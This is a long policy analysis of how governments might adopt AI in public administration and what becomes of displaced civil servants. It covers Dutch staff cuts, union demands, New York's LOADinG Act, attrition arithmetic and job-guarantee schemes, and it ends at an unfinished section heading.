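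Critics faulted the institute for using an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. Nobody has timed the work in an office, so the 40% estimate is an opinion about what is possible. It is also more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it may now be too low for what software can do. Some offices may still be unable to use that software, though. Almost 10% of English health trusts had no electronic patient records in February 2025.

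Saving staff time does not automatically save money. If software saves each of 100 clerks a fifth of the day, the office gains the equivalent of 20 posts, but the time is spread across all the clerks at about an hour and a half each. To cut 20 posts, managers have to reorganise the work so that 80 people can do all of it. Otherwise the clerks handle more cases, answer more calls or work under less pressure, which may be good uses of the time but don't reduce the payroll.

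The amount of work may also grow. Schmitz and colleagues, in a study described by The Straits Times, documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", their term for people using AI to send governments many more complaints, court claims and other requests. Most cases involve chatbots that draft polished, legal-sounding text. Offices that receive these requests may need AI just to keep up, which strengthens the case for adopting it but gives less reason to expect a smaller staff.

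### The Dutch plan

In October 2026 the Dutch government tied AI to a target for cutting staff. In *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), a progress letter to parliament on "decisive government", the cabinet promised to make the state simpler, smarter and smaller, and to present a multi-year plan within six months. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the cabinet wants to cut an estimated 25,000 full-time posts from central government. The savings should be €900 million in 2027 and rise to €3.5 billion a year from 2035.

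The cuts amount to about 15% of the Dutch central government's 160,000 posts. Police and defence are among the exempt areas. The cuts will fall hardest on ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy, where some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff. In the written questions *De Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (Moorman, Abdi and colleagues, 2026), five opposition MPs asked the education ministers whether their ministry's staff budget would fall by 30%, as the newspaper NRC had reported, and how that would affect its work.

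AI is only one part of the method. The main gain is supposed to come from simpler policies with fewer exceptions, according to an interview with Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, summarised in Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). The government also plans to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, reduce the number of advisory bodies and policy evaluations, standardise IT, sell buildings and provide one desk for every two employees. It will not set out its goals and savings for AI until early 2027.

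The Dutch parliament has passed non-binding motions calling for a 20% rise in government productivity through AI. If the amount of work stayed the same, that rise would let the state do it with 17% fewer people, slightly more than the planned cut of 25,000 posts. But if the work grew by 1% a year until 2035, the state could cut only 9%, or about 14,000 posts. The cabinet would have to cut the other 11,000 by reducing the amount of work the government does.

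Tom Lash, a journalist who covers government for De Correspondent, criticised the order of the steps in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen*. He said the cabinet is removing the money before analysing where work could be more efficient. Van der Burg seems to see the problem, since the headline of his interview with Van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, is that government must invest first and can save afterwards. Yet the first €900 million of savings is due in the same year as the AI plan.

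The Dutch target would remain even if the government adopted no AI, so slowing adoption would save none of these posts and would leave the remaining staff with less help.

Before New Zealand's 2026 election, its government also planned to cut posts, about 8,700 of them.

### Can the posts go without dismissals?

Attrition could cover the overall Dutch cut but not the deepest departmental cuts. The table uses the earlier assumption that 7% of staff leave each year, and spreads each cut evenly over nine years.

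| Cut by 2035 | Fall in staff per year | Share of leavers not replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (the average) | 1.9% | about a quarter |
| 45% | 6.4% | about nine in ten |
| 60% | 9.7% | all, plus dismissals or transfers |

A department that has to cut its staff by 45% could hire almost nobody for nine years. One that has to cut 60% would also have to dismiss people or move them elsewhere in government. Even in the average department, young applicants would bear much of the loss, because a quarter of the vacancies would disappear. This would add to the shortfall in entry-level hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among American firms.

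The Netherlands has roughly 10 million workers, so cutting 25,000 posts over nine years would remove about 0.25% of employment. Refusing the cut would therefore do little to cushion a national labour shock. It would matter more in The Hague, where many ministries are, and in the occupations that central government employs most.

### Earlier cuts and later hiring

Every Dutch cabinet since that of Ruud Lubbers, prime minister from 1982 to 1994, has wanted to cut the state, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public service, told EenVandaag that such plans sound good but don't necessarily work. One earlier Dutch programme to shrink central, provincial and local government was meant to save €6.14 billion in 2015, on top of the previous cabinet's cuts.

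Dutch central government grew from 110,700 posts in 2017 to 147,900 in 2023. The MP Buijsse cited these figures in *Motie van het lid Buijsse* (2025), which proposed that the government use AI to become smaller. The previous cabinet set a new target of cutting the budget by 22%, or €1 billion a year, while sparing the agencies that carry out policy (Ministry of the Interior, *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst*, 2025). In a letter of May 2026, the government acknowledged that central government staff still rose by 2% in 2025, and explained that the cabinet had spent that year planning the cut.

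Part of the growth came from a sensible decision to replace IT contractors with employees, which raises a ministry's headcount even if it spends less. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior made this point to MPs and said that growth had flattened in 2025, partly because of the target. Politics explains more of the growth. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid* quotes de Volkskrant, a Dutch newspaper, as saying that ministries find it hard to shrink themselves and that parliament more often asks ministers to do more than to do less.

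Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, told Bloomberg that hiring had increased after previous cuts. The state might have grown even more without those cuts, but targets alone have not kept the payroll down. If the government fully meets its new target, central government will still be almost a fifth larger than in 2018.

AI might make this attempt different, because it could reduce the work as well as the budget. But the agencies that face cuts are already short of people. The tax office often lacks the staff to collect everything it is owed, and UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, has long waits for disability reassessments, according to Joop, an opinion site. Good software could first clear the backlog there and only then free up posts. If the posts are cut before the software works, the backlog grows and the agencies have to hire again.

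*Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (Dagblad010, early December 2026) reported a debate in which a large majority of MPs wanted a more decisive government, though several said they didn't know what that meant. Opposition MP Mohammed Mohandis asked what the government would stop doing if it had fewer officials. He supported using AI to lighten officials' workload, as long as people could still reach a human.

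### Experts and clerks

Supporters of fast adoption offer little to the staff whose work AI takes over. In the summer of 2026, Blair called for "not civil-service retraining, but a new cadre of workforce", which suggests hiring different people instead of preparing the current staff. Vaintrob wants agencies to train existing staff in AI, but has no proposal for those they no longer need. Van der Burg links the loss of posts to the government doing less. None of the three discusses whether the people who leave will find other work, which is the question that matters most for the buffer.

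The competence argument gives no reason to cut jobs, which only the savings argument requires. Under the competence argument, governments need skilled staff, higher pay for technical jobs, people who test models and people who can take over when a system fails, all of which cost money. In the office of 100 clerks where software can do the work of 30, Vaintrob's aims would be met if all 100 stayed and some learned to check the software, or if the office shrank to 70 and the savings paid for specialists elsewhere.

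The two can conflict. Two weeks before the cuts were announced, the Dutch cabinet wrote to parliament in *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026) that a smaller government doesn't mean one with less essential knowledge. It promised to strengthen expertise where public tasks require it and to depend less on outsiders. Yet inspectorates are among the bodies facing the deepest cuts. An inspectorate that loses its experienced staff while companies adopt AI suffers the loss of capacity that Vaintrob fears, even if the remaining inspectors have excellent software.

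## The case for adopting AI and keeping the staff

A government can adopt AI without cutting jobs. Several public-sector unions want governments to bring in AI, dismiss nobody because of it, and use the hours it saves for work that staff never get round to. If this works, a benefits office learns to use AI as early as Vaintrob would like, and its clerks get the same protection from job losses that a slowdown would give them.

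### What the unions want

New Zealand's largest trade union, the Public Service Association (2026), wants AI to make public servants "more productive, not more disposable". Its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, said in June that the union welcomes the gains in productivity but that no country has evidence that AI can replace public workers on the scale of the planned 8,700 job cuts. Fitzsimons also told the government to "slow down" because of a new law allowing automated decisions on welfare benefits, comparing it with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from benefit claimants. This objection is about bad decisions, so it could end once the system proved reliable. Fitzsimons did not ask the government to delay good software to save jobs.

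Britain's Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS) has roughly 170,000 members in the civil service. In 2024 its executive acknowledged reports that AI could bring real efficiencies, and the union announced a campaign to make AI "improve, not dehumanise" work (PCS, 2024). Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026) lists seven areas that PCS wants to negotiate with the Cabinet Office, the ministry that manages the civil service. On jobs, PCS wants "no job losses, redundancies, or downgrades as a result of AI". Laidlaw (2026), the union's president, writes in *The challenge of AI* that the gains should go into better pay, shorter hours and better services "rather than simply reducing headcount".

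These uses draw on the same saved time. If software saved a fifth of everyone's time, as the Tony Blair Institute estimated, a four-day week on full pay would use all of it, and claimants would wait as long as before.

PCS also wants a say over the pace of adoption. Under its proposal, departments could not introduce or redesign any AI system without consulting the unions and getting their agreement, and a "stop-action clause" would let deployment be paused. In New York, a bill listed by BillTrack50 (2026) would make public employers tell unions twelve months before starting to buy an AI system. Pace and headcount are separate choices in principle, but a union with a veto could slow adoption whether or not any job was at risk. A believable promise to keep staff, however, might speed adoption up. Clerks know best which parts of their work software could do, and they have little reason to point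 these out if they might lose their jobs as a result.

### What the rules forbid

In Britain, existing promises to civil servants protect their employment more than their particular posts. The civil service's redundancy principles commit departments to "taking appropriate measures to avoid compulsory redundancies", meaning dismissals because a post has gone, but leave dismissal open as a last resort. In 2008 the PCS union and the Cabinet Office agreed that departments would offer another job to surplus staff who wanted to stay, as Personnel Today reported. A local branch, PCS VA Branch (2008), told members that the deal was "not an absolute guarantee of job security". PCS Independent Left, a faction within the union, still thinks the protection is too weak, and its *Special NEC to Debate 2025 National Ballot* calls the current process for moving staff to other jobs "wholly inadequate".

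Some pay deals go further and rule out compulsory redundancies, as does an offer to staff at the Highlands and Islands airports in Scotland, reported in PCS's *News from the NEC* (2026). But even under such a promise, an employer can shrink quickly by paying people to leave. Markson's *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office cut its staff from 6,190 to 5,390 in the last quarter of 2025 after running voluntary exit schemes.

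New York State has the strictest rule. Its Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, became law in December 2024, and legislators have amended it three times since. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote, in a statement quoted by the state workers' union PEF (2025), that workers should help to shape AI and benefit from it. The current wording, in a bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), bans uses of AI that result in either of two things:

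- the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees, including cuts to their normal hours, wages or benefits
- the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system

The ban covers state agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities, and expires on 1 July 2028.

New York's ban on transferring duties goes much further than a no-dismissal rule. A no-dismissal rule would let software do the work of 30 clerks as long as all 100 clerks kept their jobs. Read literally, New York's law stops software from taking over that work even if nobody loses an hour's pay. This is closer to deliberately slowing AI adoption than to the policy the unions describe.

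Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history by a free-market think tank, makes this objection and adds that the law also blocks change by attrition. When a clerk retires, the office may not pass that clerk's share of the work to a machine, because the remaining clerks still perform the same duties. The original 2024 text from the New York State Senate also banned the transfer of "future duties", but legislators removed that clause before it took effect. They also twice passed requirements for people to review automated decisions and twice repealed them before they applied to any agency, but they kept the job protections in every revision.

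The law's definition of AI may leave managers more room to use it than the Manhattan Institute fears. The 2025 amendment, published by the New York State Senate, defines an "artificial intelligence system" as one that may "directly impact the public", for example by influencing who receives benefits. It excludes basic automation and systems that follow fixed rules. An assistant that drafts letters for a caseworker to check might not count. The Manhattan Institute expects cautious managers to assume that it does, because a wrong guess exposes the agency to a legal complaint.

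### A dispute in Nassau County

Nobody seems to have tested the New York law in a formal case yet. The Manhattan Institute searched court rulings and the decisions of the state's Public Employment Relations Board, which settles public-sector labour disputes, and found none under the act. Some complaints may be pending, since they often stay private for a year or more until the board decides them.

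The closest case began on Long Island before the law covered local government. On 26 September 2025, the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), which represents clerks and paralegals, filed a claim against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office. PoliticsNY's *Union says DA office used AI to undercut overtime* (2025) reports that the union accused the office of using AI to reduce members' overtime pay, in breach of their contract. According to Long Island Press (2025), the software came from SVAM, a local company that sells AI and tools for automating routine computer work. CSEA says more than 200 people rallied against the bots, which enter case details into the office's system.

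Since then, legislators have extended the act to counties. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells members that AI can no longer displace them or take over their existing duties. The Manhattan Institute thinks a complaint like Nassau's could now rely on the act as well as the contract. It might still fail. The act protects only non-overtime hours, so the union would have to argue that the bots had taken over existing duties. The county could answer that copying case details from one place to another is basic automation, which the act does not cover.

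### How far attrition can go

British figures show how many posts a government could close without dismissing anyone. In the year to March 2026, 37,945 people left the civil service (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Statistics*). Of these, 17,085 resigned and 10,895 retired, a total of 27,980, or 74%. The rest include 3,555 people who were dismissed and 2,690 who took a payment to go. The civil service employs about 558,000 people, so roughly 5% of them resign or retire each year.

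If the government filled none of these vacancies and the same share of staff left every year, 95% would remain after one year, about 90% after two, and about 77% (0.95⁵) after five.

| Vacancies from resignation and retirement | Posts closed in five years | Share of the civil service |
|---|---|---|
| None filled | 126,000 | 23% |
| None filled, but resignations as low as in 2020–21 | 110,000 | 20% |
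| Half filled | 66,000 | 12% |
| Three-quarters filled | 34,000 | 6% |

At this rate, the office of 100 clerks takes about seven years to shrink to 70, compared with five years in the earlier example, where 7% left each year. The civil service's total turnover is 6.9%, but that figure includes dismissals and paid exits.

The second row matters most in a labour shock. In 2020–21, during the pandemic, 2.3% of civil servants resigned, compared with 3.1% in the latest year. People keep secure jobs when there are few others to go to, so attrition would slow just when AI was removing office jobs elsewhere. This would strengthen the buffer, since fewer civil servants would be competing for scarce jobs, but the government would pay its surplus staff for longer.

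### Which posts could go

In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the British civil service most open to automation. They split 283,484 job adverts published since 2018 into 2.7 million tasks and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Fifteen experts who scored a sample of the tasks ranked them in much the same order as the models did. The models estimated that, on average, AI could do 36% of the work in a role.

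The researchers then sorted roles by how much of the work AI could do and how much that varied between tasks. If every task in a role is moderately automatable, there are few tasks to rebuild the job around. Another role with the same average may combine data entry, which software can do, with interviews, which it can't.

| Category | Tasks | Full-time posts | Average share AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
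| Displacement | Highly exposed throughout | 30,730 | 48% |
| Augmentation | Highly exposed on average, but mixed | 92,197 | 47% |
| Concentrated | Less exposed, with a few exceptions | 92,053 | 35% |
| Insulated | Less exposed throughout | 276,730 | 32% |

The sorting rule sets the size of each group, so the 30,730 in the first row is not a count of jobs at risk. Ledingham and colleagues took the quarter of posts with the highest average exposure, then the quarter of those with the least variation. This puts one post in sixteen in the displacement group, however good AI becomes. Even in these roles, AI could do less than half the work, and the researchers don't predict that the roles will disappear.

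The group is still useful for working out whether a government could close the most exposed posts without dismissals. If all 30,730 posts closed within five years, resignations and retirements inside the group would account for only about 7,000 of them. The other 24,000 people would have to move to vacancies elsewhere in the civil service, where they would fill about one in five of the posts that people leave. This is feasible on paper, but it would be harder in practice if the vacancies were for prison officers in Kent and the surplus clerks worked in Newcastle.

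Ledingham and colleagues expect the change to come slowly and mainly through attrition, because many staff leave voluntarily and the unions are strong. It may already have started. They compared 949 kinds of job, each defined by department, profession and grade, and found that recruitment had weakened more where AI could do more of the work. From November 2023 to October 2024, departments typically advertised about 10% fewer posts for kinds of job whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. The difference lasted until the data ended in March 2026. They had no data on which departments used AI, so they can't show that AI caused the difference.

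### The people who are not yet hired

Attrition protects current staff but leaves fewer jobs for applicants. The civil service took on 42,855 people in 2025–26, and a complete hiring freeze would turn away a similar number every year. Many would be young people who also face the drop in private hiring described earlier. If the government closed only as many posts as the displacement group contains, and spread the closures over five years, recruitment would fall by roughly 15%.

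The British civil service grew over the past decade, so its latest figures cannot show directly what a hiring freeze does to young people. Staff numbers reached 524,000 full-time equivalents in March 2026, the most since 2005 (Markson, 2026, *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000*). While the service was hiring, it became younger. People in their thirties now make up 25% of civil servants, up from 21% ten years earlier (Markson, 2026, *Young folks*). A freeze would reverse this, since existing staff would grow older and nobody would join.

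Junior posts also look like the easiest to cut. In an exercise by Ledingham and colleagues, a language model redesigned 80 civil service teams, each of which had to lose one post. The model never chose a senior role to cut. Junior grades held 21% of the posts but accounted for 45% of the net loss, and the stated reason was often that the role carried little responsibility for decisions. Real managers might choose differently, because cutting junior posts reduces the future supply of experienced staff, as in the earlier example of the tax office and its inspectors.

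Filling half the vacancies is a possible compromise. The civil service would still shrink by 12% in five years while continuing to recruit. PCS's version of the policy does more to protect jobseekers, because the government would keep every post and fill each one that became vacant, but the government would then save nothing on pay.

### Where the saved time goes

The unions' case depends on what the clerks do with the time they save. In *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the head of the Cabinet Office, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, asked how the time saved by AI would benefit the public once the government had paid for licences, training and security. He also asked how officials had calculated that AI saves each person 26 minutes a day. That figure comes from a trial in which 20,000 civil servants estimated their own savings. The Manhattan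 Institute reports that a later controlled study at the Department for Work and Pensions also found meaningful savings, so some of the saved time is probably real.

For 100 clerks, saving 26 minutes a day each adds up to about six clerks' worth of work, but in pieces small enough to be absorbed by longer emails and extra checks. Ledingham and colleagues found a similar pattern when a language model redesigned 10,000 individual roles. Where the redesign freed time, it freed an average of 2.7 hours a week, which the model mostly filled with routine reporting, such as keeping trackers and writing regular summaries. AI could do more of this new work than of the role's existing work. When the model was told to add only work that AI could not do well, tasks involving direct contact with people rose from 23% to 44% of the additions. These are a model's suggestions, not what offices have done, but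 managers who give no instructions could easily see freed time filled the same way.

Governments have plenty of useful work to put in the instructions. The Dutch disability assessments mentioned earlier are one example, and American state and local governments have many more. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) reports that in November 2023 they had twice as many openings as hires, and that a quarter of public jobs in Hawaii were vacant. Clerical staff and the officials who decide benefit claims were among the hardest to find. Understaffed teams burned out and people resigned, which created more vacancies. These figures date from a tight labour market, and recruitment is probably easier now. Where vacancies remain, they are the best place for a surplus clerk, because the post already has a budget and a defined job. But a clerk who fills one takes a job that could have gone to an outside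 applicant.

Indiana shows what can happen when a state automates and lets the experienced staff go. Shorey retells the case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. The state stopped having career caseworkers interview applicants and instead used online forms and a call centre, whose new employees could not handle the difficult cases. Refusals of benefit applications rose by 50%, and the remaining state staff had to correct the mistakes until many of them left too. Today's software is far better and would make fewer such errors, but the difficult cases it passes on would still need somebody who knows the rules.

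### The budget

Keeping surplus staff is expensive if they have nothing useful to do. If the software arrives at once and the office of 100 clerks shrinks to 70 only through attrition, the government pays for about 113 surplus clerk-years, or nearly four years' pay for each of the 30 posts. Paying people to leave costs less. Britain's National Audit Office expects exit schemes to remove about 8,500 civil servants by March 2027 for £536 million. That is about £63,000 each, or one and a half times the average civil service salary, though some of them would have left anyway. So the unions' plan makes financial sense only if the clerks' spare time is worth a good part of their pay to the public.

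In *The Re:View 16 October 2026*, Kaye (2026), policy director at the British think tank Re:State, objects to a blanket guarantee for this reason. Kaye accepts that staff need proper consultation, training and help to move to other jobs. But the government has modelled £5.2 billion of possible productivity gains and £1.1 billion of cost reductions from AI, and Kaye argues that savings on this scale are plausible only with fewer staff.

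The argument holds for the £1.1 billion in cash, but much less for the other £5.2 billion. At the average salary of about £43,000, £1.1 billion would pay some 26,000 people, fewer than resign or retire in a single year. The £5.2 billion equals about 121,000 salaries, and to take it all as cash the government would have to leave almost all the vacancies left by resignations and retirements unfilled for five years. It could instead use that part to shorten queues and improve decisions, as Kaye thinks some services should.

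PCS is preparing a strike ballot to demand guarantees against compulsory redundancies and an "end to damaging job-cut programmes". The government could rule out compulsory redundancies at little cost, because 28,000 people leave voluntarily every year. If it also promised to keep every post, it would have to find the £1.1 billion elsewhere.

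## The case for a job guarantee instead

Keeping every civil service post would do little for a bank teller whose branch has closed. A job guarantee would offer the same paid work to the teller and to a benefits office clerk whose tasks are now done by software.

### An employer of last resort

The idea comes from the American economist Hyman Minsky, who wanted the state to be the "employer of last resort", much as a central bank lends to banks that nobody else will lend to. The government offers everyone a job at the same fixed wage and lets the number of workers vary. When firms dismiss people in a slump, some of those people take the offer, so public spending rises as private spending falls, without anyone having to predict the slump or vote for a stimulus. When business picks up, firms that need staff offer slightly more than the fixed wage, workers leave the public pool and public spending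 falls again.

Supporters claim that the pool steadies prices as well as jobs. Many economists think inflation speeds up when unemployment falls below a certain level, known as the NAIRU (the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). Central banks usually fight inflation by raising interest rates, which puts some people out of work, and firms can then resist pay demands because other applicants are waiting. Under a guarantee, the people in the pool limit pay demands as the unemployed do now, because firms can hire them instead. They are also easier to hire than people who have been out of work for a year, because they are used to working and have a recent employer to vouch for them.

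*A counter inflationary job guarantee for the UK* (2026) proposes a permanent, voluntary scheme that would pay £15 an hour, or £31,200 a year for a 40-hour week, for work in areas such as care, public amenities and environmental repair.

The claim about prices is weaker than the claim about jobs. The guaranteed wage has to stay fixed while other wages move, but a government with several hundred thousand guaranteed workers would face constant pressure to raise it. The pool of guaranteed workers also restrains pay only in jobs its members could do, so a surplus of care assistants would not hold down electricians' pay. And the job offer pushes up the lowest wages. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Imbert, Mejia-Mantilla and colleagues, 2021) studied a public works programme that Ethiopia introduced in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Addis Ababa. It estimates that private wages in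 the city would rise by 18.6% once the programme covered all of it. This would be a one-off rise rather than continuing inflation, and it would help poor workers, but prices would probably rise somewhat too. Nobody has tested the claim about prices in a rich country, where trials have been far too small to affect them.

### Why Tcherneva changed the proposal

Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, has written about Minsky's proposal since 1996 and is one of its best-known advocates. In *After the Wreckage* (April 2026), she argued that a pool that grows and shrinks with the economy is no longer enough. She now wants a permanent guarantee that sets a standard for all jobs and helps to rebuild public services.

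One reason to make a job guarantee permanent is that employers keep labour cheap in booms as well as slumps, through irregular hours, unpaid wages and labelling employees as contractors. A programme that empties as soon as firms start hiring sends people back to those employers. A permanent offer would give a ride-hailing driver the choice of a job with regular hours and full benefits, perhaps delivering meals to elderly people, and the ride-hailing company would have to match it. Tcherneva mentions a base wage of $20 an hour and wants every guaranteed job to come with health insurance, a pension, paid leave and free childcare.

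Another reason for a job guarantee is that the American public sector is short of staff. Tcherneva, like others, used to argue that the guarantee should be as small as possible, because she assumed the government would be properly staffed. After decades of cuts, and much faster ones in 2025, she thinks that assumption is wrong. The United States has 350 federal investigators to check the safety of about 500,000 trucking companies. She would hire enough people for public offices, clinics, nursing homes and childcare centres, and immediately offer a job to anyone still without one.

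Critics ask how a job guarantee would avoid competing with existing public jobs. Tcherneva replies that a clear line between the two is neither possible nor necessary. She had seen programmes abroad in which nobody could separate guaranteed jobs from ordinary public ones. Village councils, charities and national ministries all hired people, often for work that public employees do elsewhere.

That reply gives up part of Minsky's mechanism. His pool steadies the economy because workers leave it in a boom, but a nursing home can't function if its staff leave whenever nearby warehouses raise pay. If the government raised pay to keep them, the wage would no longer be fixed. Tcherneva says the guarantee remains a buffer, yet only the jobs offered on the spot could vary with the economy. The rest amounts to hiring more public employees, which a government could do without guaranteeing anyone a job.

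### Large schemes in Argentina and India

Argentina came closest to Minsky's design. In 2002, after its economy collapsed, the government launched Plan Jefes, which paid unemployed heads of households 150 pesos a month, normally for at least 20 hours of work a week. About 2 million people were taking part within roughly a year, so a state in crisis can enrol many people quickly if the pay is low and the projects are simple. Tcherneva, whose group's proposal partly inspired the plan, reports that it ended too soon for anyone to study its long-term benefits. The government later moved women from the jobs to cash benefits, although the women preferred the jobs.

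India's scheme has lasted much longer. A 2005 law promised every rural household 100 days a year of unskilled manual work. In a review of the research, the economist Sandip Sukhtankar calls the word "guarantee" a misnomer because officials ration the work. Official figures support this. Participating households received an average of 43 days in 2025–26, according to Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26* (2026). The yearly average has stayed between 38 and 52 days since 2008–09.

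The scheme expanded in a crisis, providing 3.89 billion days of work in India in 2020–21, the first year of the pandemic, according to IMPRI's *VB-G RAM G and Rural Employment*. It provided 1.84 billion in the first nine months of 2025–26. The government attributes part of the decline to better rural conditions. Rationing could also explain some of it, but the totals don't count people who asked for work and got none.

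The strongest evidence on India's job guarantee comes from *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023). Andhra Pradesh was introducing a payment system that used smartcards and fingerprints, and the researchers randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, with about 19 million people, received it. The earnings of participating households rose by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because private wages and employment rose too. All the sub-districts already had the guarantee, so the experiment measured the benefit of running it well.

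India replaced the 2005 law on 1 July 2026. The new act raises the guarantee to 125 days of work, and the government has budgeted 957 billion rupees as the central share, according to PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2026), a government briefing. By October the new scheme had 108.8 million active workers, according to IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). But the central government, which used to pay all the wages for unskilled work, now sets each state's allocation in advance. Most states must pay 40% of the cost within that allocation and all of the cost above it, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. An analyst quoted in Sangeetha G's *VB G RAM G* (2026) expects the states' spending to quadruple this financial year.

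This is close to the reverse of what Minsky intended. In a slump, more households ask for work, and the states have to pay for the extra days while their tax revenue is falling. A state short of money is likely to ration work when people need it most. A guarantee can absorb a labour shock only if its budget rises automatically with the number of applicants, and 20 years of legal entitlement in India have not secured that.

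### Trials in Austria and France

From October 2020 to March 2024, Lower Austria's employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The small municipality includes Marienthal, a former factory settlement and the site of a famous 1930s study of unemployment. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. The service then paid private employers to hire them, or a new social enterprise employed them in work such as childcare, gardening, carpentry and refurbishing the local museum. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one after the training turned it down.

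Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They paired the 62 initial participants by age, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had jobs, its members' income averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The early group also reported more financial security, more activity and more recognition from other people. The researchers found no significant change in physical health or attitudes to risk, which they had not expected to change so soon.

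They also compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar Austrian towns. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1% of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment didn't rise. Over three and a half years, participants worked for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Time outside the labour force fell from 314 days to 201. This last result matters for how fast governments should automate, because in Levy Yeyati's model the worst harm of fast automation comes from people who give up on work for good.

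Kasy and Lehner tested another common worry, that people would stop looking for jobs once they could count on a guaranteed one. Residents who had been unemployed for less than nine months, and so did not yet qualify, found work faster than similar people elsewhere. But participants rarely moved into ordinary employment. Of the 555 extra days in work, all but about 40 were in subsidised jobs. Kasy and Lehner point out that this move was not the main aim, and that many participants were unlikely to manage it.

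INET Oxford's 2023 *Marienthal job guarantee policy briefing* forecast that the programme would cost almost exactly as much as unemployment benefits, but the final accounts show monthly spending of €1,092 per person, 28% more than the €850 spent in the other towns. Participants' incomes rose by about as much as the extra spending up to the end of 2022, and roughly 30% of the programme's costs returned to the state as taxes and social insurance contributions. A government could reasonably think this good value, but it would still need to fund the extra spending.

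France has tried the idea in many more places. Since 2016 it has run a scheme called *territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée* (areas with no long-term unemployment). In each area, a local committee identifies useful work that nobody is doing and directs volunteers to firms set up to do it, which offer permanent contracts at the minimum wage. The scheme began with 10 areas, and 83 gained approval in its second phase, according to *Vers une garantie d'emploi*, an evaluation that the government's planning office, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, presented in September 2025.

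The scheme's association, TZCLD (2025), welcomed the evaluation and said it opened the way to a permanent scheme. The French upper house supported a bill to make the scheme permanent, but its committee removed the obligation for *départements*, the middle tier of local government, to take part, for reasons given in Sénat (2026). The amended text went back to the lower house in June 2026, less than seven months before the experiment was due to end. Tcherneva complains that governments underfund such programmes and design them to be temporary, and the French case partly supports her. It also shows how slowly a careful guarantee grows, since the scheme had reached fewer than 100 areas after ten years.

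### Would it suit office workers?

The people in these schemes differ from those whose jobs AI is likely to take. The first participants in Marienthal were 45 years old on average and had been unemployed for about four and a half of the previous ten years. Fewer than half had any education beyond compulsory schooling, and almost a third had a recorded health condition or disability. A guaranteed job gives someone in that position more money and a reason to get up, but a 45-year-old accounts clerk who has worked continuously since the age of 20 would compare it with the job they had just lost.

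A guaranteed job would often pay much less than the public service job it replaced. The guaranteed job in Marienthal paid around €1,500 a month in 2020, when the local average wage was €3,308. The British proposal is more generous, but its £31,200 salary is still 27% less than the civil service average of about £43,000. Junior clerks earn less than that average and would lose less, while a senior caseworker might lose a third of their salary or more.

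Raising the guaranteed wage would reduce the loss, but at £43,000 the scheme would attract many people from lower-paid private jobs, including those in care homes that are already short of staff. Employers would also find it hard to hire from the pool. The wage has to be low for the scheme to work as a floor. To protect the clerk's income as well, a government could add wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between an old salary and a new one for a few years. Tawil recommends trials of this. It would be cheaper than a high guaranteed wage because payments would be temporary and go only to people who had lost earnings.

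A displaced clerk loses a career as well as pay, and graduates whom firms no longer hire lose the start of one. A year of helping in a community garden won't train a 22-year-old graduate as an accountant. The Austrian scheme made people wait nine months and the French one serves the long-term unemployed, so neither would reach that graduate soon. A guarantee designed for job losses from AI would need to admit young people at once and offer them training that leads to other work.

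Tcherneva rejects the idea that guaranteed jobs are inferior, and she wants to fill gaps "at every skill level", with training and certificates where the work requires them. She also has a good answer to the claim that there would be nothing useful to do, because hospitals, schools and homes for elderly people need more staff now, and the American agencies she lists have too few inspectors. If the jobs carried proper pay and training, a former claims processor might do well as a school administrator or a fraud investigator. But these are ordinary public jobs, with standards that some applicants will not meet. Minsky wanted to "divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment", and the offer extends to every applicant, so the guarantee has to find other work for anyone a school rejects as unsuitable.

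Organisers of a job guarantee need skill as well as money. Marienthal's social enterprise, which employed 45 people, had to win orders, fit tasks to each participant's health and hours, and provide instructors and social workers. Giving 300,000 people the same support would take thousands of such organisations.

### If the pool never shrinks

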